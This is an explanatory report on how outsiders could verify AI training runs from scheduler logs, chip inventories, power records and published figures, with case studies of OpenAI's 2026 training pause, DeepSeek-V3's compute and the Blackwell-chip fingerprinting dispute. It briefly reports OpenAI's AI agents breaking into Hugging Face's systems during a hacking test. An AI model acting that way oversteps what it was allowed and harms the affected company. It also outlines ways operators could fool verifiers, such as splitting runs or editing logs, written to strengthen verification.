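# How to prove that an AI training run took place: evidence from scheduler logs, chip inventories and facility records

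## What has to be shown, and what makes a record good evidence

Verifying an AI training run means checking, from records and measurements, whether a developer trained the model it claims to have trained, at the time and on the hardware it claims. A regulator may need to know this to apply a law, and a rival state may need to know it to judge whether a treaty partner is complying. The field is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025, and they warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or seriously tested.

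The operator runs the chips and makes a declaration of what ran, when, and on which chips. The verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator or another state, checks that declaration.

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the model's performance on its data or tasks. Large runs need a cluster of thousands of AI chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) on a fast shared network. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, logs who ran what, when and where. Machines break down during a run that lasts weeks, so the training software also saves, at intervals, copies of the weights called checkpoints. Operators keep logs and checkpoints to get the work done and to bill for it, not to provide evidence against an operator who may be dishonest.

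### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had since stopped reinforcement-learning training on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a high score.) OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind, while smaller training runs and tests continued. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, it said it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

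Neither post contains a log, a chip count, the start and end dates of the two weeks, or a statement from anyone outside the company who had checked. These omissions don't suggest that the account is false, but an outsider would have trouble specifying what to check. OpenAI described the large run as "planned" in August, then said in September that it had "restarted" it. A run that never began leaves no checkpoints, whereas a suspended run leaves a last checkpoint from which the resumed run has to continue, so the two descriptions call for different evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned "runs", while the post mentions only one. The stated scope of the two-week pause also changed, from the latest models intended for deployment to "certain frontier training", including some of the training for a model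 named Astra.

The US government does not seem to have been better placed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release, but does not mention any records. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported doubts from online commenters, some of whom asked what evidence people outside the company could see. One suspected that "paused for safety" might become a standard way to explain a training run that was going badly. People outside the company would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a failing run.

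To confirm the pause, a verifier would want the scheduler logs of every cluster that could have hosted the paused work, from before the pause until after 28 August, and a list of the chips in those clusters. Checking for an idle data centre would not settle the question because, by OpenAI's own account, other work continued throughout. For a suspended run, the verifier would also want the last checkpoint before the pause and the starting point of the resumed run. If the two match, that run made no progress in between, but someone could still have kept training a copy of the same weights on other chips.

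### Three claims, and one about what did not run

Consider a simpler declaration: "We trained this model in May, on these 20,000 chips." It bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

Execution is the claim that someone carried out the stated computation. This needs evidence because an operator could have copied a finished model and invented a training history for it. Workload identity is the claim that the computation used a specific model, code and data. It is much stronger than a claim about workload class, which is only the kind of computation, such as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work. Power readings may distinguish a busy cluster from an idle one without showing which model the cluster is running. Participating hardware is the claim that specific chips did the work.

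Evidence for one of these often has no bearing on another. Any suitable chip can perform a given computation, so a computation does not by itself reveal which hardware performed it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out. A verifier who repeats part of a training run and gets the same numbers learns something about execution and identity but nothing about the chips. An inspector who reads serial numbers off the racks learns which chips are there but not what they computed. Operators' public statements rarely give even that much detail. For example, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the Astra run used more than 100,000 GPUs, a round figure that does not identify individual chips.

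OpenAI's pause, by contrast, is mostly a claim that something did not run. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can demonstrate a capability but cannot demonstrate the absence of a hidden team or job. The best remedy they describe is to account for as much computing power as possible. Computing power is finite, so the more of it an operator can show went to permitted work, the less remains for anything else.

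The bookkeeping needs some units. A GPU-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it computed anything useful. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and training compute is a count of these. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves, connects the two:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{GPU-hours} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

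Suppose that OpenAI had 100,000 GPUs available during the pause. Over two weeks (336 hours), a full account would cover 33.6 million GPU-hours, and missing one per cent would leave 336,000 unaccounted for. If each GPU has a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation (both round assumptions), those hours amount to about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the entire training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. A record that covers 99 per cent of GPU-hours could therefore still omit a training run about four-fifths the size of BLOOM's. Whether that matters depends on the claim. Such a run is small compared with the largest runs of 2026, but it could be large compared with the "smaller-scale training" that OpenAI says it continued.

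The method also assumes that the verifier knows of all the chips. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make any account based on known chips misleading, though they add that money and skilled people used for known production are not available for hidden production.

Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on this kind of accounting. The verifier has to establish that the operator declared its computations accurately, that those computations obey the rule in question, that the known clusters did nothing undeclared on a large scale, and that no large unknown clusters exist. An operator can cheat by defeating only one of these checks, and a rational one will choose the check with the lowest detection probability (the chance of finding a violation of a given size). The regime is therefore about as good as its weakest check, except that, as Baker and colleagues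 note, small violations at several points can add up to a large one. They also say a verifier could in principle confirm a halt to development, because forbidden training produces a new and better model with a suspect history. That helps only if the verifier eventually gets to examine the model.

### Four tests of a record

Whatever the claim, a verifier can put the same questions to any record offered in support of it.

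Is the record authentic, meaning that it is what the operator says it is and nobody has altered it since? A scheduler log for August passes if its hash matches one that the operator handed over in August. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the string beyond recognition, and finding a second file with the same string would take an impractical amount of computing. An operator can therefore hand over the hash today and the file next year, and the verifier can recompute the hash to check that the file is the same. A hash used this way is called a commitment, because it fixes a record in advance without revealing it. If the content is easy to guess, the operator first adds a long random number so that nobody can identify the content by hashing guesses. OpenAI could have published one such hash a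 day throughout the pause without giving away any secrets.

Commitments stop an operator from changing a log later, when it knows what the verifier is looking for, but they don't stop it from hashing a log that was false from the start.

A claim that something did not happen depends on the record being complete. A log that shows no reinforcement-learning jobs for two weeks proves little if it covers only one of the operator's four clusters. Completeness is hard to judge from the record alone, because a verifier will notice a missing entry only if something else leads them to expect it.

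A good record is independent of the operator. An electricity supplier's meter readings meet this test, but a power chart from the operator's own dashboard does not. Unfortunately, the most independent records tend to be the least detailed. The electricity supplier knows how much power was drawn but not which model was trained, and the people who know which model it was all work for the operator. Cloud providers' records fall in between. According to Ansari, providers already collect chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and they have no obvious motive to lie on a customer's behalf. But each provider sees only its own machines, and none sees the chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

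A record is better evidence if it is linked to other records. A log entry, for example, is worth more if its job number also appears inside a checkpoint and its machine numbers also appear on a supplier's delivery notes. With each link, a forger has one more document to falsify consistently, ideally one that someone else holds. Links also create a risk for honest operators. An article in War on the Rocks, a US outlet on strategy and defence, warns that even a series of bare compliance reports can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Anyone who combines them with power data, satellite images and job advertisements may be able to infer the laboratory's development schedule.

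### What auditors and courts accept

Financial auditors and judges have long dealt with self-interested record-keepers. International Standard on Auditing 500 requires an auditor to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. "Sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality, which means relevance and reliability. Evidence from outside the company generally counts as more reliable than the company's own. Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are right. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that they are wrong. Someone who had read OpenAI's logs and interviewed a few engineers could perhaps have offered limited assurance about the pause, but reasonable assurance would have required testing those logs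 against other sources.

Auditors are supposed to stay sceptical, but auditing standards have traditionally let them accept a document as genuine unless something about it raises doubt. The standards are written for a mostly honest company that may contain some fraud, not for one that has fabricated all its records.

The US Federal Rules of Evidence start from a different idea, that a business needs accurate records for its own purposes. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for a record made at or near the time of the event by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied, if the business kept it in the course of a regular activity and regularly made such records. A custodian or other qualified person must vouch for this, and the opposing side can still defeat the exception by showing that the record's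 source or the circumstances of its preparation make it untrustworthy. A scheduler log kept for running and billing jobs fits this description well. A log that an operator creates only for the verifier fits it less well, because the operator doesn't need that log to be accurate for its own business.

Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification that a copy of data matches the original, based on a process of digital identification, typically a comparison of hashes. With either certificate, the party offering the record does not need to call a witness to authenticate it. The other side can still argue that the content is false or incomplete. Certification also depends on the certifier's honesty, and for a training cluster the certifier would usually be the operator's own employee.

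Both traditions therefore rely on the record-keeper, and both have penalties for record-keepers who lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out material deception by the company. According to Ansari, the highest level would include short-notice inspections of facilities and destructive testing of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues regard the lowest level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible.

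### Four adversaries

How much reliance is too much depends on the verifier's adversary. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, based on their means of attacking a chip. For judging records, sorting adversaries by which records they can write is more useful.

An honest operator can write all of the records and has no wish to falsify any, but can still make mistakes. Clocks drift, logs go missing, and two teams count the same job twice. Complete and linked records are enough to catch such mistakes, and ordinary auditing works well here. Existing AI rules are mostly designed for this kind of operator. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

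A cheating cloud customer is in a weaker position, because the provider runs the machines and keeps the log. The customer's best option is to make accurate records misleading. Ansari cites a RAND model in which someone divides the training of BLOOM into 58 jobs of $10^{22}$ FLOP each. If those jobs go to different providers, each provider's log is authentic and complete for its own machines, but none contains a large run. Only comparing the providers' logs would reveal it.

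The operator produces the scheduler log, the chip inventory and the power dashboard, so a cheating operator could falsify all three. Harack and colleagues borrow a term from cryptography, the covert adversary, for a party that follows the rules only where breaking them might get it caught. Against such an operator, the verifier needs records made by others, or devices the operator cannot quietly alter. It may also need information from the operator's staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the measures a verifier could have ready soonest, although their value depends on how many employees know of the violation and how loyal they are.

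The hardest case is a state acting with its companies. The electricity supplier, the customs office and perhaps the chip manufacturer may be on the operator's side, so records that looked independent in the previous case no longer are. Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of finished chips one at a time, and thinks a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing is the greater danger. Ansari considers hardware that reveals tampering the realistic standard, because no hardware will resist every attack. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since these parties should notice a violation before an international verifier does. Failure to report would then be evidence of complicity.

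States will not accept unlimited checking. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which both declare every training run above a set size, and a joint secretariat compares tamper-evident records with chip inventories. The secretariat could also learn from these checks how fast each side can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national-security work. The article's precedent is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

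## Estimating compute from declared figures: the EU rule and the DeepSeek-V3 dispute

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties of a company that offers a general-purpose AI model, which the Act calls the provider, depend partly on how much computation was used to train the model. The provider calculates that figure itself. For the models discussed here, the provider is also the operator.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider also has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of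 the Commission that enforces these rules, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A provider may estimate compute by any method, as long as in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. It must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. The Commission allows such a wide margin partly because some providers have to make their estimate before a run has finished. The margin matters near a threshold, because a provider that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is within the tolerance even if the true figure is $1.04 \times 10^{25}$.

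Under the guidelines, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities counts toward the $10^{25}$ threshold, including compute used to generate training data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out diagnostic tests, failed experiments and exploratory research that helped only by teaching its engineers something. It may also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from, a technique called distillation. These exclusions make sense in a rule about one model's capabilities, but they are awkward for anyone who wants to account for all of an operator's chips, because failed and exploratory runs also use GPU-hours.

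The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers the AI Office has had since then. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might be more useful than document requests when a provider's documents are false.

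The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's (2026) *AI Round-Up*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. One set asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects, so the Office may not yet have tested anyone's compute figure.

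It isn't obvious how the Office would test a declared figure. Evaluating a finished model shows what it can do, not how much computation went into training it. An evaluator with access to the model's weights, also called parameters, could count them, but would still have to take the amount of training data from the provider's own records. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

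### The two formulas

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips. It is the same conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP as before, with the number of chips and their running time in place of GPU-hours:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the time they ran, in seconds, $H$ is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, $H$ is an average weighted by the number of each type.

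$U$ causes the most trouble. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays a percentage called GPU utilisation, which is the share of time the chip was running anything. It can be near 100 per cent while the chip does a third of the arithmetic it could. A provider that put this number into the formula would in that case overstate its compute about threefold. The European Commission's worked examples assume a utilisation of 50 per cent.

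The architecture-based method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and the guidelines give it only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

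The two methods use different records, so a verifier can compare their results if a provider discloses the inputs to both. A provider that invents a chip count then also has to invent a token count to match.

### DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published enough figures for both methods in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Many developers disclose far less. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and found no public information about the training chips for more than 40 per cent of them.

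V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and reports that this main stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

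Only the active parameters do any arithmetic on a given token, so $P$ is 37 billion:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The hardware method starts from 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about $9.6 \times 10^{9}$ chip-seconds. The H800 has the same peak rate for AI arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, about $989 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At full utilisation, the chips could have performed about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The two methods agree if $U$ is about 35 per cent, which is plausible for a large run and slightly below the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta reports for Llama 3.

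DeepSeek, however, did most of its matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format called FP8, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. Utilisation falls to about 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak. The compute stays the same, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. But a provider or verifier who assumes a value for $U$ will get twice as much compute with the 8-bit peak as with the 16-bit one. Neither peak is exactly right for V3, since DeepSeek kept some operations at higher precision. The guidelines explain how to average $H$ over different chips, but not over different precisions on the same chip.

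These are the estimates for pre-training that follow from DeepSeek's published figures under different assumptions:

| Method and assumption | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, 35% utilisation | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak, 35% utilisation | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
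| Hardware, 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

At the Commission's customary 50 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit peak, the hardware-based estimate is $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The architecture-based estimate is 31 per cent lower, so an honest provider who made that assumption would fall just outside the permitted margin. At 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak, and with the two later stages included, the hardware-based estimate is $9.9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the threshold for systemic risk. The last row of the table applies the formula for dense models to V3's full 671 billion parameters. The result is far over the threshold, but the hardware figures rule it out because the H800s would have had to run at three times their 8-bit peak.

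The comparison can therefore expose a gross error, but it is much weaker against a moderate lie. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens and reported only half of them, utilisation would have been 69 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which would look suspicious in a 16-bit run, but only 35 per cent of the 8-bit peak, which would not look suspicious in an 8-bit run. Even if the token count is right, the reported hours could be wrong. A verifier who accepts any utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak would accept any figure between 1.5 million and 4.6 million GPU-hours.

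DeepSeek's figures are also less independent of one another than they look. Its stated rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, gives exactly the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours. The company seems to have calculated the total this way instead of adding up the hours in its job logs. That is a reasonable shortcut for a research paper, especially as DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. But the total could omit hours lost to broken machines and restarts, so an auditor should not expect the logs to match it exactly.

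DeepSeek has published V3's weights, so anyone can count the parameters. The token count and GPU-hours are known only from the company's own statements, and EU law may provide little further evidence for now. V3's training compute was about a third of the Act's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty if the licence and the release meet certain conditions. Even without the exemption, a provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

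### Other chips and other runs

The calculation gives the same answer for any chip with the same peak rate, and the dispute over DeepSeek's hardware has largely been about two such chips, the H800 and the H100. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the links between chips without changing the arithmetic rate for AI work. US export rules already barred the H100 from China, but Nvidia could sell the H800 there until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. If DeepSeek had used 2,048 H100s and called them H800s, the figures above would be the same.

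Slower chips are easier to exclude. Nvidia's older A100 has a 16-bit peak of $312 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second and no 8-bit floating-point mode, so A100s would have needed an impossible 110 per cent utilisation to do the work in the declared hours. Faster chips cannot be excluded this way, because they could have done the same work in the same hours at lower utilisation.

The arithmetic also does not help with runs that DeepSeek left out. The company says its totals exclude earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so each of the two runs took about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than the Commission's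 lower threshold. Together they used about 8 per cent as much compute as V3's pre-training, but DeepSeek's total and the count that the EU asks for both leave them out.

Much of the public argument overlooked this exclusion. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The figure covers one successful run and excludes the experiments, the salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek never claimed that it included them.

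DeepSeek's table of training costs also has no separate line for data generation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the company, V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. During post-training, however, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train that R1 model does not count towards V3's total, but the compute used to generate its outputs does if DeepSeek kept them private.

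### The argument over DeepSeek's hardware

Outsiders soon gave figures much larger than 2,048. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but he offered no evidence. Around the same time, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's supply at a similar total, without a count of the chips. Its estimate covered a mix of Hopper chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20), which it believed DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it.

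Both numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's account of V3. A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them, about 4 per cent of its stock. The larger stock would, however, leave more room for undeclared work. During the roughly 54 days of V3's pre-training, the other 48,000 chips could have supplied more than 60 million GPU-hours.

The allegations from US officials concern a later model, presumably DeepSeek-V4, which came out in April 2026. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to Hopper, which the United States bars from China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's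 best chip despite US ban, official says*. DeepSeek did not respond. A spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry said that it was not aware of the circumstances, as Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports. The official may be right, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the official is anonymous and the evidence is undisclosed.

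In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small non-profit group called Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of traces that hardware had left in model weights. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of these values, and PyTorch, the software that most developers use, divides the writing of them among parallel threads on the chip. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which one thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other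 Chinese AI models were trained using…*.

Training then changes nearly all of the starting values, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that would reproduce these unchanged values, then ran the matching settings on physical chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 unchanged values he tested in DeepSeek-V3, while a B300, a Blackwell chip, failed to. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly, and the H100 did not match. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, it gave the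 right answer every time.

This partly supports DeepSeek's account of V3, because Hopper chips generated the starting values. But the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, so it can't show whether DeepSeek used the permitted chip or a prohibited one.

For V4, the analysis supports the official's allegation about Blackwell chips but not the allegation about Inner Mongolia. DePue found additional numerical signs in V4-Flash that exclude the one alternative he could think of, a specially configured AMD chip. Tom's Hardware points out that it does not appear to be illegal for a Chinese company to rent Blackwell chips in another country. Writing the starting values also takes little time compared with training, and a developer can do it on one machine and train on others. According to the report, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*,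 the trace "supports, without proving," the inference that Blackwell chips were also used for the training.

According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them, and no outside group has yet repeated all of the tests on physical chips. His code is public, which should make repeating them easier.

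The trace is especially useful as evidence because DeepSeek left it unintentionally. Future models may not contain one, because a developer who has read the analysis can generate the starting values on an ordinary processor or overwrite the unused rows before releasing the weights. In February, the US official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its use of American chips. DeepSeek left these in, perhaps because it did not know about them, but developers can no longer assume that others are unaware of them. The method also requires published weights, so it does not work on the closed models of most leading US developers.

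DePue's group estimated the number of chips as well, and put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, at about 3,000 Blackwells. This amounts to running the two formulas backwards. Set them equal and solve for $N$:

$$N \approx \frac{6 \cdot P \cdot D}{L \cdot H \cdot U}$$

An analyst can read $P$ from the weights and infer a possible value for $H$, but has to guess the rest. If DeepSeek had published V3's token count but not the size of its cluster, an analyst who assumed a run of two to three months at 20 to 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak would estimate between 1,100 and 3,200 chips. DeepSeek's own figure falls well within this range, but so would many false ones. For V4-Pro, the training data and the length of the run are also uncertain, and the study describes its estimates as low-confidence. In any case, 3,000 chips would be the number used in one run, not DeepSeek's total stock.

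### A duty to report and a duty to be audited

The EU requires a provider to write down its compute estimate and produce it on request, but nobody outside the company has to examine the estimate unless the AI Office decides to. In Illinois, the governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the law requires a developer of frontier models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither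 requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the Illinois law as a step from self-reporting to external verification.

The difference between a duty to report and a duty to be audited matters most when nobody suspects anything. If a developer only has to report, a false figure can go unchecked for years, whereas an annual outside audit requires it to have records ready that can support its answers to the auditor's questions. The bill also regulates the auditor's access and the retention and publication of the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

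Under Illinois' version, the developer hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. The penalties are small: at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, and $3 million for later ones. The larger problem for verifying compute is that the audit covers compliance with the Act's own obligations. DLA Piper (2026) lists the main ones as a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, transparency reports, risk assessments and reports of safety incidents. None of these is a declaration of how many chips a run used or for how long, so an auditor could probably meet the law's requirements without checking a scheduler log.

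The EU therefore requires developers to declare a compute figure but does not require routine audits, while the routine audits required in Illinois need not cover compute. Combining the two requirements would be a modest legal change, but an auditor would need more than the published totals. For DeepSeek-V3, the auditor would need the job records behind the 2.664 million GPU-hours and a list of everything else that ran on the company's chips in the same months.

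## What a scheduler log shows: Meta's Llama 3 run and research clusters

Almost every large cluster already has the kind of job records an auditor would request from DeepSeek. Slurm, a free scheduler that many research clusters use, is a convenient example because its documentation is public.

A job begins when a user submits a script that specifies the program to run and the machines it needs. Slurm gives the job a number, notes the time and puts it in a queue. A training program can't start on half of its chips, so Slurm waits until enough machines are free and allocates them together. (Slurm calls a machine a node. In an AI cluster, a node is typically a server with eight GPUs.) When the program ends or a node fails, Slurm adds the time and a code for how the job ended. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays these records, lists more than a hundred fields. These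 are the most useful to a verifier:

| Slurm field | What it contains | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account | Who submitted the job and under which account | Workload identity |
| JobName, SubmitLine, WorkDir | A name the user chose, the full command, the working directory | Workload identity |
| Container | The path to the software package the job requested | Workload identity |
| Submit, Start, End | Times | Execution |
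| State, ExitCode | How the job ended | Execution |
| ConsumedEnergy | Energy used, in joules | Execution |
| NodeList, AllocTRES | Names of the nodes, and the resources allocated on them | Participating hardware |
| FailedNode, Restarts | The node whose failure stopped the job, and the number of restarts | Participating hardware, execution |

The record is limited evidence that training took place, because it shows only that Slurm reserved certain nodes for a program between two times and that the program then ended. A program that did nothing for a week would leave the same times, nodes and exit code as a week of training. The energy field could distinguish the two, but SchedMD warns that it is accurate only when a job has its nodes to itself.

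The log is even weaker evidence of which workload ran. The user chooses the job's name, and a path gives only the location of a file, whose contents someone can later replace. Slurm can keep a copy of the script, but only if the administrators have turned that option on. The log is better evidence of which hardware took part, though it records server names, not chip serial numbers.

An operator may also unintentionally hand over a printout that is accurate but incomplete. By default, Slurm's `sacct` command displays only jobs since midnight on one cluster, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. If Slurm has put a job back in the queue, `sacct` displays only the latest attempt, with a new submission time. A verifier should therefore specify the exact query or, better, ask for a copy of the whole database. Even a full copy may contain edited records, because users or administrators can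 use standard commands to change some fields afterwards, including the comment and one of the exit codes.

### One training run, many jobs

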